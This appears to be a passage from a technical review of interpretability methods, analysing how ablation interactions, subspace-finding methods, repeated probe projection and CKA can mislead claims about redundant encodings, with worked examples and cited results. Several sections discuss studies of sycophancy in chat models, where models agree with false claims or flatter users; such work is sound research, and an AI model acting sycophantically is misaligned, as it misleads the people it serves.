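So KL grows with the square of the logit change. Suppose removing A and removing B each change the logits by δ, and the two effects add. The joint change is then 2δ, which has four times the variance. If each single drop is 1, the joint drop is 4 and the interaction is 4 − 1 − 1 = +2. This positive interaction makes a purely additive code look like a hidden load.

More generally, if A and B change the logits by δ_A and δ_B and the changes add, the interaction in KL is approximately the covariance of δ_A and δ_B, again weighted by p. It is positive when the two parts tend to raise and lower the same tokens' logits, zero when their effects are uncorrelated, and negative when one tends to raise the logits that the other lowers. For an additive code, then, the sign of the interaction in KL shows whether the parts have similar effects on the logits, not whether they are copies.

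The factor of four holds only for small changes. With two equally likely tokens, moving the margin by 0.2 gives a KL of 0.0050, and moving it by 0.4 gives 0.0199, almost exactly four times as much. Moving it by 8 and by 16 gives 3.31 and 7.31, a ratio of 2.2. When the intact model is confident the ratio can exceed four, as it does if we treat the two codes above as a choice between just two tokens:

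| Code | Measure | D(A) | D(B) | D(A,B) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | Accuracy (points) | 0 | 0 | 100 | +100 |
| Additive | Margin (logits) | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Additive | KL (nats) | 0.170 | 0.170 | 1.075 | +0.735 |
| Redundant | Accuracy (points) | 0 | 0 | 100 | +100 |
| Redundant | Margin (logits) | 0 | 0 | 3 | +3 |
| Redundant | KL (nats) | 0 | 0 | 0.829 | +0.829 |

The interactions in KL are nearly the same for the two codes, but the single drops differ. They are zero for perfect copies and small but nonzero for additive shares. KL is therefore more informative than accuracy, as long as the researcher looks at the single drops and not only at the interaction.

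Switching from KL to the increase in loss on the correct token doesn't help, because the two differ only by terms that are linear in the logit changes, and these cancel out of the interaction when the code is additive. In the example, the loss rises by 0.265 nats for each single ablation and 1.265 nats for the joint ablation, so the interaction is again +0.735 nats.

A simple correction is to record the full set of logit changes from each single ablation, add them, and compute the KL that this sum would produce. This prediction replaces the sum of the two single KLs as the baseline for the joint KL, and for an additive code the difference is zero.

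### Massive activations in Qwen

A real split shows how misleading a single interaction can be. In many language models, a few coordinates take enormous values at a few token positions. These massive activations can put nearly all of the variance in the residual stream along one direction, the first principal component (PC1). In Qwen-2.5-7B, PC1 accounts for 99.9 per cent of the variance at the middle layer.

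Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, study what this does to sparse autoencoders (SAEs), networks that rebuild an activation as a sum of a few learned directions called features. They took the 50 features that did the most damage when removed individually from Qwen, and split each one's contribution to the activation into a part along PC1 and a part orthogonal to it. Removing the whole contributions of all 50 raised the loss by 5.652 nats per prediction. Removing only the parts along PC1 raised it by 4.433, and removing only the orthogonal parts raised it by 1.982. The joint increase minus the sum of the two separate increases gives an interaction of −0.763, a moderate shared load.

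Two design choices affect how to interpret these numbers. The joint arm deletes only the contributions of 50 features, so it avoids the problem of pairing a subspace with its full complement, which would delete the whole activation. The baseline is the model with the intact SAE spliced in, not the original model. That SAE leaves 33 per cent of the variance outside PC1 unexplained, so the experiment measures damage beyond what this reconstruction error already causes.

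Delisle and Tan also selected 141 features by how closely they align with PC1, regardless of how much damage they do. The same split on these features gives the opposite sign.

| Features removed in Qwen (loss increase in nats) | Whole | Along PC1 | Orthogonal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50, one at a time, drops added up | 5.504 | 0.276 | 5.072 |
| Top 50, all at once | 5.652 | 4.433 | 1.982 |
| 141 aligned features, all at once | 7.719 | 6.114 | 0.662 |

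For the 141 features, the interaction between the PC1 part and the orthogonal part is +0.943. This is the opposite sign from before, although the model, layer and method of splitting are the same, so neither sign describes how Qwen stores PC1. Of the nine models that Delisle and Tan tested with features selected by alignment, six have interactions within 0.1 nats of zero. In Pythia-70M, removing the orthogonal parts (1.240) does more harm than removing the whole contributions (1.071).

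In the first two rows of the table, an apparently complementary load consists of a very large hidden load and a large shared load that happen to offset each other. The joint drop along PC1 is sixteen times the sum of the single drops, while the joint drop in the orthogonal part is well under half the sum. For the whole contributions, the single drops sum to 5.504 and the joint drop is 5.652, so the 50 features look additive. (The joint runs used a different number format because the original one overflowed.)

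Delisle and Tan's account of how SAEs represent PC1 explains both. Suppose PC1 is the x axis and the activation is (2, 0). One feature could supply it, or two features could write (1, 3) and (1, −3), whose y components cancel. Removing either of the two leaves a y component of size 3 and a squared error of 1² + 3² = 10. Removing both leaves no y component, and the squared error is 2² = 4. So in the orthogonal direction, removing part of a cancelling set does more harm than removing all of it. Along PC1, each of the 50 features supplies a small part of a very large component, and the model seems to tolerate losing any one of them but not all of them.

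The method of choosing the 50 features probably strengthens this effect. Ranking features by the damage from removing them one at a time favours those whose removal breaks a cancellation. Another training run is also unlikely to reproduce these features. On average, only 6 per cent of Qwen's top 50 have a match in a second SAE trained from a different starting point. The interaction between these features may therefore reflect one particular autoencoder more than the language model.

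### Motion, colour and the remainder

The motion and colour subspaces in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* come from small recurrent networks, not from the vision or language models it also examines. A recurrent network updates one hidden state at each time step and has no separate layers writing to a residual stream. In this case the hidden state has 256 units. Ten such networks received noisy evidence about motion and colour, plus a signal indicating which one to report. With two possible answers, guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5.

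| Removed at every time step | Accuracy on motion | Accuracy on colour |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.872 | 0.872 |
| Motion subspace | 0.508 | 0.836 |
| Colour subspace | 0.846 | 0.558 |
| Remainder | 0.724 | 0.720 |

The paper describes the information in the remainder as "shared or redundant". The similar drops in performance on the two tasks support "shared", but the other drops are evidence against a redundant copy. For example, the networks do little better than chance on motion when the motion subspace is removed, even though the remainder and the colour subspace are intact.

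The experiment did not ablate the motion subspace and the remainder together, and measuring accuracy after a joint ablation would have told us little. On the motion task, the two single drops add up to 0.512, but accuracy can fall by only 0.372 before it reaches chance. Unless the ablated networks did worse than guessing, the interaction (the joint drop minus the sum of the single drops) would have to be −0.140 or lower, whatever the encoding. Part of that apparent shared load would come from the floor of the accuracy scale. The networks output two logits, so the same runs could also be scored by the margin between them, and additive contributions to that margin would show up as additive.

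## How does the choice of subspace change the answer?

Before comparing the drops from ablating A, B and both together, a researcher has to find the two subspaces. Two reasonable methods can pick subspaces at the same layer of the same model whose removal has very different effects, so an encoding can look redundant under one method and like a single direction with no backup under the other.

### Six ways to find a subspace

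| Method | Directions it selects | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | The line from the average activation without the behaviour to the average with it | Labelled inputs |
| Principal components | Those along which activations vary most | Activations |
| Linear probe | The weighted sum that best predicts a label | Labelled inputs |
| Repeated probe-and-project | A probe's direction, then a fresh probe's direction in what remains, and so on | Labelled inputs |
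| Distributed alignment search | Those whose contents, when swapped between two runs, change the output as intended | Pairs of inputs and the model's outputs |
| Neighbour-distance partition | A split of the whole space in which each part's activations cluster tightly | Activations |

In *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*, Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) use the difference of means to study agreement and flattery in chat models. They average the activations of examples that show a behaviour and subtract the average of examples that don't, which gives one direction. To get a subspace, they repeat this on nine datasets and apply a singular value decomposition to the nine directions. The weakness of this method is that the direction includes every average difference between the two sets of examples, including prompt length or topic if the researcher hasn't balanced them.

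Principal components are computed without labels, so they capture the directions of greatest variance, which in Qwen come from a handful of massive activations. *Gotta Catch them all* had a similar problem when it gave a model different sycophantic personas for the same situation. The resulting activations had a cosine similarity of about 0.99 because the situation accounted for nearly all the variance. The paper therefore subtracted the activation under a neutral persona and computed the principal components of the differences.

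Of the six methods, only distributed alignment search uses the model's output. The researcher chooses the number of dimensions for the subspace, rotates the activation space, and swaps that many of the first rotated coordinates between runs on two inputs. Gradient descent then adjusts the rotation until the output changes as it should if only one variable had changed. In the lunch example, swapping the payer from a "Ben" prompt into an "Anna" prompt should produce "Ben". This method optimises the subspace for swapping instead of deletion, and a swap can succeed through a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

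Huang and Hahn's method rotates the space, divides the rotated coordinates into groups, and minimises the distance from each activation to its nearest neighbour within each group. If a group holds one variable with three values, the activations form three tight clusters. If it also holds an unrelated variable, the same activations spread over more combinations of values, and neighbours lie further apart. The method uses neither labels nor outputs, so the researcher has to work out afterwards what each group represents.

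### The same plane, split two ways

A two-coordinate example shows how much the method matters. Let y be +1 if Anna paid and −1 if Ben did, with the two equally common. The layer holds

h = (y + n₁, y + n₂)

where n₁ and n₂ are independent, normally distributed noise with variances 1 and 4. Later layers add the two coordinates and output "Anna" if the sum is positive, which gives the right name 81 per cent of the time. The best linear probe gives the less noisy coordinate four times the weight and reaches 87 per cent.

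| Direction removed | Method that finds it | Fresh probe afterwards | Model afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87% | 81% |
| (1, 3.3) | Principal components | 72% | 72% |
| (4, 1) | Linear probe | 65% | 65% |
| (1, 1) | Difference of means | 50% | 50% |

(The last two columns agree after each removal because only one dimension is left to read.)

The interaction measured by the four arms depends on how the plane is split into two orthogonal directions. If A is the probe's direction and B is orthogonal to it, removing A lowers accuracy by 16.9 points, removing B raises it by 5.4 (because B carries more noise than signal), and removing both lowers it by 31.4. The interaction is +19.9, a hidden load. If A is (1, 1) and B is (1, −1), removing A alone or both directions lowers accuracy by 31.4 points, removing B alone doesn't change it, and the interaction is zero.

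Measuring the margin instead of accuracy removes the interaction from both splits, because the model just adds the coordinates. But the single drops still differ between the splits. The average margin is 2. In the first split, ablating A lowers it by 1.47 and ablating B lowers it by 0.53, which looks like a distributed encoding. In the second, ablating A lowers it by the full 2 and ablating B doesn't change it.

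### Why a good decoder can be a poor thing to delete

In the example, the probe's direction differs from the model's because the probe can weight coordinates by their reliability, while later layers have fixed weights. A probe can put most of its weight on coordinates that later layers don't use.

Differences in units can also make an ablation result misleading. Researchers usually train probes on standardised activations, with each coordinate divided by its standard deviation. Suppose a probe gives equal weight to two standardised coordinates whose standard deviations are 10 and 0.01. In the original units the weights are 0.1 and 100, so the probe's direction lies almost entirely along the coordinate that barely varies, and projecting out that direction hardly changes the activation.

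Jiang screens for this by comparing the variance along the probe's direction with the variance along random directions, and doesn't interpret a single-direction drop if the ratio is below three. Most of the models have ratios in the tens. A pretrained Mamba, which updates a running state instead of using attention, averages 1.0 on one task. Deleting its probe direction lowers performance by 0.02 per cent, but with a ratio that low, we can't tell from the drop whether the model uses the information.

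Choosing the layer by probe accuracy can also miss the layer where removal has the largest effect. Jiang fine-tuned Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M to track how deeply brackets nest, then fitted and removed one direction at each layer in turn. Pythia's probe is most accurate at the last layer (98.8 per cent), where removing the direction reduces above-chance performance by 18.6 per cent. The largest reduction, 30.2 per cent, occurs four layers earlier. The gap is much larger for Mamba, where removal reduces performance by 0.7 per cent at the last layer, again where the probe is most accurate, and by 46.3 per cent four layers earlier. The peak reductions vary by about 20 points between training runs, so their exact sizes are not reliable.

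Sometimes no single layer is best. In one small Mamba, several layers allow perfect decoding, and the usual rule of taking the layer with the highest accuracy picked layer 2 in two training runs and layer 3 in the other two. The drops were 12 to 14 per cent at layer 2 and zero at layer 3. This difference comes from the choice of layer, but averaging the drops would suggest that the four models differ. Jiang instead takes the earliest layer within half a point of the highest accuracy.

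### Removing directions until a fresh probe fails

Jiang's main experiment addresses how many directions a researcher should remove. It uses small four-layer networks of five types: a transformer, two versions of Mamba, and two older recurrent designs (LSTM and GRU). Each learned three tasks. In Parity, the network reports whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. In S₃, it reports the running result of a series of reorderings of three objects, which has six possible values. In Dyck, it reports the bracket nesting depth, which has eleven possible values.

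The refitted probe's recovery on the bracket task was typical. Across all tasks, the accuracy of a probe refitted after one deletion was within 0.02 of the accuracy before deletion in 58 of the 60 training runs. Deleting all the directions that a multi-class probe uses didn't prevent recovery either.

Jiang therefore ran the repeated procedure from *Null It Out* until no probe beat chance or 100 of the layer's 128 directions were gone. The hook then removes all the collected directions from the running model. Jiang reports the damage as

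(clean accuracy − ablated accuracy) / (clean accuracy − chance)

so that 1 means the model has fallen to guessing. On Parity and S₃, removing one direction costs between 0 and 4.9 per cent on this scale. Removing the whole collection costs 0.78 to 0.98 in nine of the ten combinations of task and network. Random subspaces of the same size cost at most 0.039.

| Task and network | Directions removed (mean) | Fresh probe afterwards | Drop | Random drop |
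|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, transformer | 96* | 0.656 | 0.945 | 0.001 |
| Parity, Mamba | 72 | 0.512 | 0.464 | 0.000 |
| Parity, Mamba-2 | 66 | 0.517 | 0.972 | 0.000 |
| Parity, LSTM | 100* | 0.859 | 0.965 | 0.000 |
| Parity, GRU | 100* | 0.646 | 0.779 | 0.024 |
| S₃, transformer | 96* | 0.194 | 0.968 | 0.039 |
| S₃, Mamba | 97* | 0.222 | 0.974 | 0.010 |
| S₃, Mamba-2 | 77 | 0.184 | 0.981 | 0.021 |
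| S₃, LSTM | 100* | 0.561 | 0.925 | 0.000 |
| S₃, GRU | 100* | 0.349 | 0.853 | 0.028 |

An asterisk means the procedure reached the 100-direction limit before a probe fell to chance, which is 0.5 for Parity and 0.167 for S₃.

Jiang's appendix reports larger one-direction drops on Parity, 19 per cent for Mamba and 32 per cent for the transformer, for what appears to be the same measurement. The paper doesn't reconcile these with the lower figure. Under either set of numbers, the repeated procedure does far more damage than removing a single direction, but "almost nothing" may understate the effect of removing one.

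The asterisks also matter, because Jiang's objection to single-direction ablation applies to seven of the ten rows. A drop in performance can't show that a model needs some information if that information is still there. After 100 removals, a fresh probe still reads parity from the LSTM with 86 per cent accuracy, yet the model has lost 96.5 per cent of its above-chance performance. Much of the information remains, but no longer in the form that the model's later weights were trained to use.

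One training run of Mamba on Parity shows the opposite. Removing 23 directions brought a fresh probe down to 0.514 but didn't change the model's performance. Jiang treats this as the one case where a completed erasure had no effect. The result is odd for a final layer. In the pretrained Mamba, only a normalisation step and the output layer follow the last block. If the small networks share this design, their output layer is itself close to a linear probe, so if it still gets parity right, a fresh probe should be able to as well. The normalisation might explain the difference, but so might a badly fitted probe.

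Removing 100 of the 128 directions at random does almost no harm on Parity and S₃. A random subspace of that size contains, on average, 78 per cent of the squared length of any given direction. The remaining 22 per cent is probably enough to settle a two-way or six-way choice if the signal was strong to begin with. Dyck's nested brackets require finer distinctions, and removing 100 random directions there causes drops of between 0.31 and 0.64, so a drop from removing a subspace of that size is hard to interpret. Jiang therefore also compares the networks after 32 removals, where the transformer drops by 0.83 (random: 0.04) and the two Mambas by 0.56 and 0.67 (random: 0.03 and 0.01). The random drops for the LSTM and GRU are still 0.28 and 0.14, which makes their results weaker.

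Jiang repeated the experiment on pretrained models with 768 dimensions, removing up to 256 directions.

| Model and task | Fresh probe before and after | Drop | Random drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M, Parity | 0.981 → 0.538 | 0.713 | 0.024 |
| Mamba-130M, Parity | 0.980 → 0.635 | 0.886 | 0.013 |
| Pythia-160M, Dyck | 0.985 → 0.420 | 0.918 | 0.418 |
| Mamba-130M, Dyck | 0.987 → 0.492 | 0.713 | 0.103 |

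Only 4 of the 16 training runs reached chance within the limit. The drop of 0.713 for Pythia on Parity is a rough figure, with a standard deviation of 0.35 across four runs. Jiang concludes from the unfinished runs that wider layers hold the target "far more redundantly" than narrow ones. This conclusion treats the number of directions removed as a measure of redundancy, but there is a good mathematical reason not to.

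### One direction can be enough

For any single number f that depends on the input, there is one direction whose removal leaves the activations with no linear information about f. Let c be the vector of covariances between f and each coordinate of h. After c has been projected out, every weighted sum that a probe can still form has the form w·h with w at right angles to c. Its covariance with f is

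Cov(w·h, f) = w·c = 0

so no linear regression can predict f from what is left.

If f is a weighted sum of the coordinates, f = v·h + constant, then c = Σv, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. Deleting a probe's own direction can therefore fail, because the probe learns v, the direction to read along, but the direction to delete is Σv. These directions are the same only if v is a principal direction of Σ.

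In the earlier example, Σ has rows (2, 1) and (1, 5), and the probe's direction is (4, 1). Multiplying them gives

Σv = (2 × 4 + 1 × 1, 1 × 4 + 5 × 1) = (9, 9)

which points along (1, 1), the difference of means. For a two-way label this always happens, because the covariance of each coordinate with the label is proportional to the difference between its two class averages.

Projecting out the difference of means gives both classes the same average activation. A linear classifier trained with a standard loss then can't do better than a constant guess. Its loss is convex, so replacing the scores within each class by their average never increases the loss, and here both classes have the same average score. With K classes, removing the directions that join the class averages (at most K − 1) has the same effect. That means one direction for Parity, five for S₃ and ten for Dyck, far fewer than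 the 66 to 100 that Jiang removed.

### Can both results hold?

Jiang's results and the covariance argument are compatible because they concern different directions. Jiang shows that removing a probe's direction leaves the information readable, and that removing dozens of probe directions usually destroys the behaviour. The covariance argument shows that removing a single better-chosen direction would erase the linear information. We therefore can't infer from the many probe directions that the model stores many copies of the information.

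In the two-coordinate example, two components might each write y along one axis, with some noise of their own. Or one component might write y once along (1, 1), with the noise coming from elsewhere. The activations have the same distribution in both cases, so any procedure that uses only the activations will remove the same number of directions.

The number of steps also depends on the units. The repeated procedure needs two steps in the example. If we halve the second coordinate, both noise variances become 1, and the best probe's direction is (1, 0.5), which is also the difference of means. The procedure then finishes in one step, although the activations hold the same information. More generally, if the noise is independent and normally distributed and each probe is the best linear one, a single copy takes as many steps to erase as there are different noise levels among the coordinates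 it is written to. In a layer with 128 coordinates that all have different noise levels, one copy could take 128 steps to erase completely.

This leads to a prediction that would be easy to check. If Jiang's small networks end with a normalisation step and a linear output layer, their answer on Parity depends on one weighted sum of the last layer's normalised activations. Deleting the direction given by that sum's weights would make the model give the same answer to every input. Deleting the difference of means instead should also remove most of the performance, provided the activations in each class are spread fairly evenly around their average. The near-zero drops from deleting one probe direction would then be due to the choice of direction rather than to a backup.

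The prediction is weaker at earlier layers because later layers aren't linear. Equal averages rule out linear decoding, but two classes with the same average can still differ in their spread or in how their coordinates combine. Removing 100 of 128 directions leaves much less of this information. The drop after removing one mean-difference direction may therefore understate how much the model depends on the variable. The drop after removing 100 may include damage to other information in those directions.

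Nonlinear features also show that successful refitting doesn't imply a copy. Suppose the feature is p² + q², where p and q are independent and have the same distribution. An estimate fitted to p alone is partly accurate. If we delete p and refit using q alone, the new estimate is just as accurate, even though q contributes a separate half of the feature and isn't a copy of p.

This limits what Jiang's accuracy drops can show about whether an encoding is redundant or distributed. When removing one direction causes a small loss and removing many causes a near-total loss, there is a hidden load in accuracy, which copies and surplus additive shares produce equally well. Successive probe directions are also poor candidates for A and B, because the procedure defines each one as whatever the earlier ones missed. The transformer trained on Dyck is probably an example of heads writing along the same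 direction, as discussed earlier. Its four first-layer heads attend in almost identical ways, and Jiang infers that no single head is necessary, even though the directions they all write to are necessary.

### A null result and an unverified sweep

In *ORDO*, Luan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to make language models that accept video better at judging motion. They trained three models on clips whose labels depend on frame order, then tested them on 164 real clips of objects speeding up or slowing down. Before training, Qwen3.5-9B chose between the two answers at chance (52 per cent), although a probe on the final token at an early layer could read the correct answer with 83 per cent accuracy. After training, the model chose correctly 90 per cent of the time, and the information was readable through to the last layers.

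Luan and colleagues tested whether the trained models relied on this information by removing 1, 4 or 16 directions found by repeated probing. This changed accuracy by at most 1.2 points, or two clips out of 164, while removing random subspaces changed it by up to 0.6 points. They conclude that these directions are not the only carrier of the decision, and suggest that the encoding is redundant or nonlinear.

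Incomplete removal would explain the result just as well. Each set of directions came from about 82 clips, in models whose activations have thousands of dimensions. With so few examples, a probe can separate the classes perfectly by fitting noise, so its direction may have little to do with motion. The hooks also acted only at the final token. The video frame tokens still carried the label, and attention could bring it back along other directions. The paper doesn't report refitting a probe after the 16 removals, which would show whether the label was still readable. Jiang's pretrained Mamba lost almost nothing after one deletion but 0.886 after 256, so a null result at 16 directions is weak evidence of what a larger removal would do.

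*Primitive Subspaces Mediate Few-Shot Transfer in VLAs* (Singh, Happi and colleagues, 2026) reports the opposite pattern in robot control. The models turn camera images and instructions into movements, and a probe at layer 24 identifies which of four basic actions (pick, insert, remove or place) is under way. The researchers remove subspaces of several sizes and report the success rate on new tasks, which is 0.62 with no removal.

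| Dimensions removed | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action subspace | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Random subspace | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.57 |

The sweep isn't evidence yet, because the captions of the paper's main results figures, including the one for this ablation, carry the note "Numbers are illustrative pending verification". If the numbers were confirmed, they would suggest that almost all of the damage comes from about four directions. The levelling-off would in any case reflect the number of classes, because four class averages differ along at most three directions. A four-class probe also supplies only four directions, and the paper doesn't explain how the 8- and 16-dimensional subspaces were built.

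### Sycophancy: adding, removing and reading the remainder

*Gotta Catch them all* uses system prompts to induce three modes of sycophancy in Gemma-2-9B, which are agreement out of warmth, agreement to win approval, and agreement to avoid conflict. For each mode, it applies three tests to the principal components described above. It adds them to a neutral run, removes them from a sycophantic run, and trains a probe on their complement.

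| Test | Warmth | Approval | Conflict avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the behavioural shift recovered by adding 8 directions | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.40 |
| "Necessity" score from removal (layer 22) | 0.063 | 0.008 | 0.012 |
| Recall of a probe on the complement (layer 18) | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.31 |

The test in the first row adds the mode's average shift to a neutral run. It leaves everything else in the activation intact, unlike a keep-only test, which would delete the rest. It therefore shows that the shift is enough to produce the behaviour in a model that is otherwise working normally.

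The paper reads the high scores for adding and the low scores for removal as evidence of substantial redundancy. But the two rows use different scales. The first divides by the full effect of the persona. The second is

(KL after removing the subspace − KL after removing random directions) / (KL after deleting the whole layer − KL after removing random directions)

where each KL compares the altered run with the intact sycophantic one. Deleting a whole layer at the final token is far more destructive than any change of persona. Suppose that it gives a KL of 5, that switching from the sycophantic persona to the neutral one gives 0.05, and that removing random directions does nothing. Removing a subspace that held the entire mode would then score only 0.05 / 5 = 0.01. A fairer denominator would be the KL between the sycophantic and neutral runs, which would put both tests on the scale of the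 behaviour itself.

The complement probe results are also evidence against extra copies in other directions at the same layer. If the probe chose among the three modes, guessing would give a recall of 0.33, and two of the three scores are slightly below that. Hardly any linear information about those modes seems to remain outside the subspace. But the removal affects only the final token at one layer, so later attention heads can read the mode again from the persona prompt. Any backup is more likely to be at other token positions than in other directions.

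Vennemeyer and colleagues divide sycophancy differently, into sycophantic agreement with a user's false claim, genuine agreement with a true one, and praise. In Qwen3-30B, the directions for the two kinds of agreement are almost the same in the early layers (cosine about 0.99) but nearly orthogonal by layer 25 (0.07), while the direction for praise stays nearly orthogonal to both throughout. The paper rightly doesn't treat these angles as proof of separate mechanisms. Later layers can combine orthogonal directions, so the effect of ablating one may depend on whether the other is also ablated.

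Vennemeyer and colleagues test for independence by adding a multiple of each direction to the residual stream and counting how often each behaviour occurs. Adding the sycophantic-agreement direction increases sycophantic agreement and leaves genuine agreement and praise largely unchanged, and the other two directions are similarly selective. They also report that the effects persist after they project out the other behaviours' directions. This is good evidence that each direction can change one behaviour without the others, but it doesn't show that the direction is necessary for the behaviour, because adding a direction can change a behaviour even when removing it would not.

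## Can representational similarity (CKA) reveal redundancy?

Every new subspace, and every pair, needs its own ablation run. Comparing stored activations takes much less compute, and if two subspaces arrange the same inputs in the same way, that may suggest that either could replace the other. The usual measure of this similarity is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed for comparing neural networks.

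### What CKA measures

Run a model on n inputs and record its activations in two places. X holds the first set, with one row per input and one column per coordinate, and Y holds the second. After subtracting each column's mean, linear CKA is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. If X and Y have one column each, this is just their squared correlation.

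Kornblith and colleagues show that the numerator also compares two n × n tables, XXᵀ and YYᵀ, entry by entry. Each table lists the dot products between the activations for every pair of inputs. The survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) explains that CKA is therefore the cosine of the angle between the two tables. The score is 1 when the tables match up to an overall scale and 0 when no column of X is correlated with any column of Y. CKA can use other kernels (ways of scoring the similarity of two inputs), but *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) says the linear one is used almost everywhere.

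CKA stays the same when X is rotated or multiplied by a constant, but changes when some directions are stretched more than others. *Ablate and Rescue* wrongly says that CKA is invariant to invertible linear transformations, citing Kornblith and colleagues, whose paper argues that a similarity index shouldn't have this property. They prove that any index with this invariance gives the same score to all full-rank representations when there are at least as many coordinates as inputs. They also argue that relative scale is meaningful, since networks trained from different starting points develop similar large principal components.

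CKA's sensitivity to scale is deliberate and helps it match corresponding layers of separately trained networks. But it is a drawback when looking for redundancy, because a later layer with large enough weights can use a small component just as well as a large one.

CKA also differs from the angle between two subspaces. Let the columns of U and V be orthonormal directions for two subspaces at one layer, and let Σ be the covariance matrix of the activations. The CKA between the two components is

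‖VᵀΣU‖² / (‖UᵀΣU‖ ‖VᵀΣV‖)

If the activations vary equally in every direction, Σ cancels, which for two k-dimensional subspaces leaves ‖VᵀU‖²/k, the average squared cosine that Sharma and colleagues used to score overlap. For example, the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) score 0.36 on both measures. Real activations are correlated and vary more in some directions than in others, so the two measures can give completely different scores.

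### One signal in two orthogonal directions

Suppose h = (s, s), where s is +1 if Anna paid and −1 if Ben did. A is the x axis and B is the y axis. The subspaces are orthogonal, so their overlap is 0, but the two columns of activations are identical, so their CKA is 1. Here are four things that later layers might compute from the two components a and b, with the drops in the score for the correct name:

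| Later layers compute | D(A) | D(B) | D(A,B) | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| a/2 + b/2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| sign(a + b) | 0 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| a if a = b, otherwise 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Only the third model has a redundant encoding. In the first, B holds a perfect copy that the model never uses. CKA is 1 for all four models because it depends only on the activations, and the models differ in how they use those activations.

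Other similarity measures have the same limitation. *Dissecting Jet-Tagger Through Mechanistic Interpretability* reports high cosine similarity between L0H1 and L0H2, the pair with the suspicious joint drop, and takes this as consistent with redundancy. But we would expect high similarity whether the heads write copies of the same signal or each add part of it along one direction.

CKA can't count copies within a subspace either. The activations (s, s) and (√2·s, 0) differ only by a 45-degree rotation, so they have the same CKA with any third set of activations. CKA therefore can't distinguish two copies of a signal from one copy that is √2 times as large. *Contravariance Theory* (2026), a mathematical paper on when networks that compute the same function must have similar representations, makes the related point that duplicating a feature changes its weight in CKA just as rescaling it does.

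### One signal under different noise

CKA can also be close to zero when two subspaces both hold the signal in full. Let

X = (s, 10n₁) and Y = (s, 10n₂)

where s, n₁ and n₂ are independent and have variance 1. Anyone can read s exactly from the first coordinate of either one. If later layers can run on either copy, the encoding is redundant.

Dividing by the number of inputs, XᵀX and YᵀY are both diagonal with entries 1 and 100, so each has norm √10,001. The only nonzero entry of YᵀX is the 1 that comes from s. Hence

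CKA = 1 / 10,001 ≈ 0.0001

Less extreme noise also lowers CKA. If the noise has standard deviation σ, CKA is 1/(1 + σ⁴), which is 0.5 for σ = 1 and 0.06 for σ = 2.

*Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) derives a general bound for wide networks. If one of two otherwise identical representations contains a lot of irrelevant noise, their CKA is at most of the order of √(k/P), where k is the dimension of the noise-free representation and P is the number of data points. *Contravariance Theory* proves that CKA can approach zero even between networks that compute the same function.

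These values assume unlimited data. In a finite sample, n₁ and n₂ are slightly correlated by chance, and with 100 inputs the measured CKA in the example averages about 0.01, a hundred times its true value. That is still low, but the error grows with the number of coordinates. With n inputs, two unrelated sets of d equally variable coordinates have an expected CKA of about d/(n + d), which is 0.5 when n = d. A few hundred prompts can therefore make two unrelated subspaces of a few hundred dimensions look fairly similar. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) found that linear CKA between vision models stabilized once about 10,000 images were used. An unbiased version of CKA is available for small samples.

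### A few large components can decide the score

Suppose a researcher deletes some principal components from a set of activations and compares the result with the original. If component i has variance λᵢ, then

CKA = √(sum of λᵢ² over the components kept / sum of λᵢ² over all components)

Squaring the variances gives the largest components most of the weight. *Geometric Stability* (2026) tested this on synthetic activations whose components shrink in size as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on. Removing the first component lowered CKA from 1.000 to 0.273, and removing the second as well lowered it to 0.136. The formula gives 0.276 and 0.135. It also implies that deleting every component except the first would leave CKA at 0.96.

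Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, showed that CKA can stay high after a representation loses task-relevant information. They deleted principal components from BERT's last layer, smallest first, and trained probes on what remained to classify the sentiment of sentences. They counted a change in CKA as detectable once it exceeded the usual difference between two networks trained from different random initializations. The change became detectable only after they had deleted 97 per cent of the components, when probe accuracy had already fallen from 80 to 63 per cent (chance is 50).

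Two other measures reached their thresholds earlier. Orthogonal Procrustes distance, which rotates one set of activations to fit the other as closely as possible, did so with about 85 per cent of components deleted, when accuracy was 70 per cent. Projection-weighted CCA, which is based on correlations between the best-matching directions, did so at about 55 per cent. But in a different test, projection-weighted CCA wrongly rated the same layer in two separately trained networks as less similar than distant layers within one network. CKA did better on that test. *Normalized Space Alignment* (2024), which proposes a rival measure, repeated the deletion test on an image classifier and put CKA's threshold at 99 per cent.

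CKA can also fall sharply without any change in what a network does. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, copy a set of activations and move some of the points in the copy a distance c along one direction. As c grows, the CKA between the original and the copy tends to

ρ/(1 − ρ) × (‖mean of the unmoved points‖² / mean squared length of all points) × √d

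where ρ is the fraction of points left in place and d is the effective number of dimensions. If the next layer's weights are orthogonal to that direction, the move has no effect on the network's computation.

Moving a single point is enough to make CKA very small. The factor ρ/(1 − ρ) is then n − 1, but because the original activations are centred, the mean of the unmoved points has only 1/(n − 1) of the outlier's original length. If the outlier originally had average length, the limit is √d/(n − 1). With 10,000 inputs and d = 25, CKA falls to about 0.0005, although the other 9,999 activations are identical. Davari and colleagues also give an optimisation procedure that greatly raises or lowers CKA while changing a network's behaviour little.

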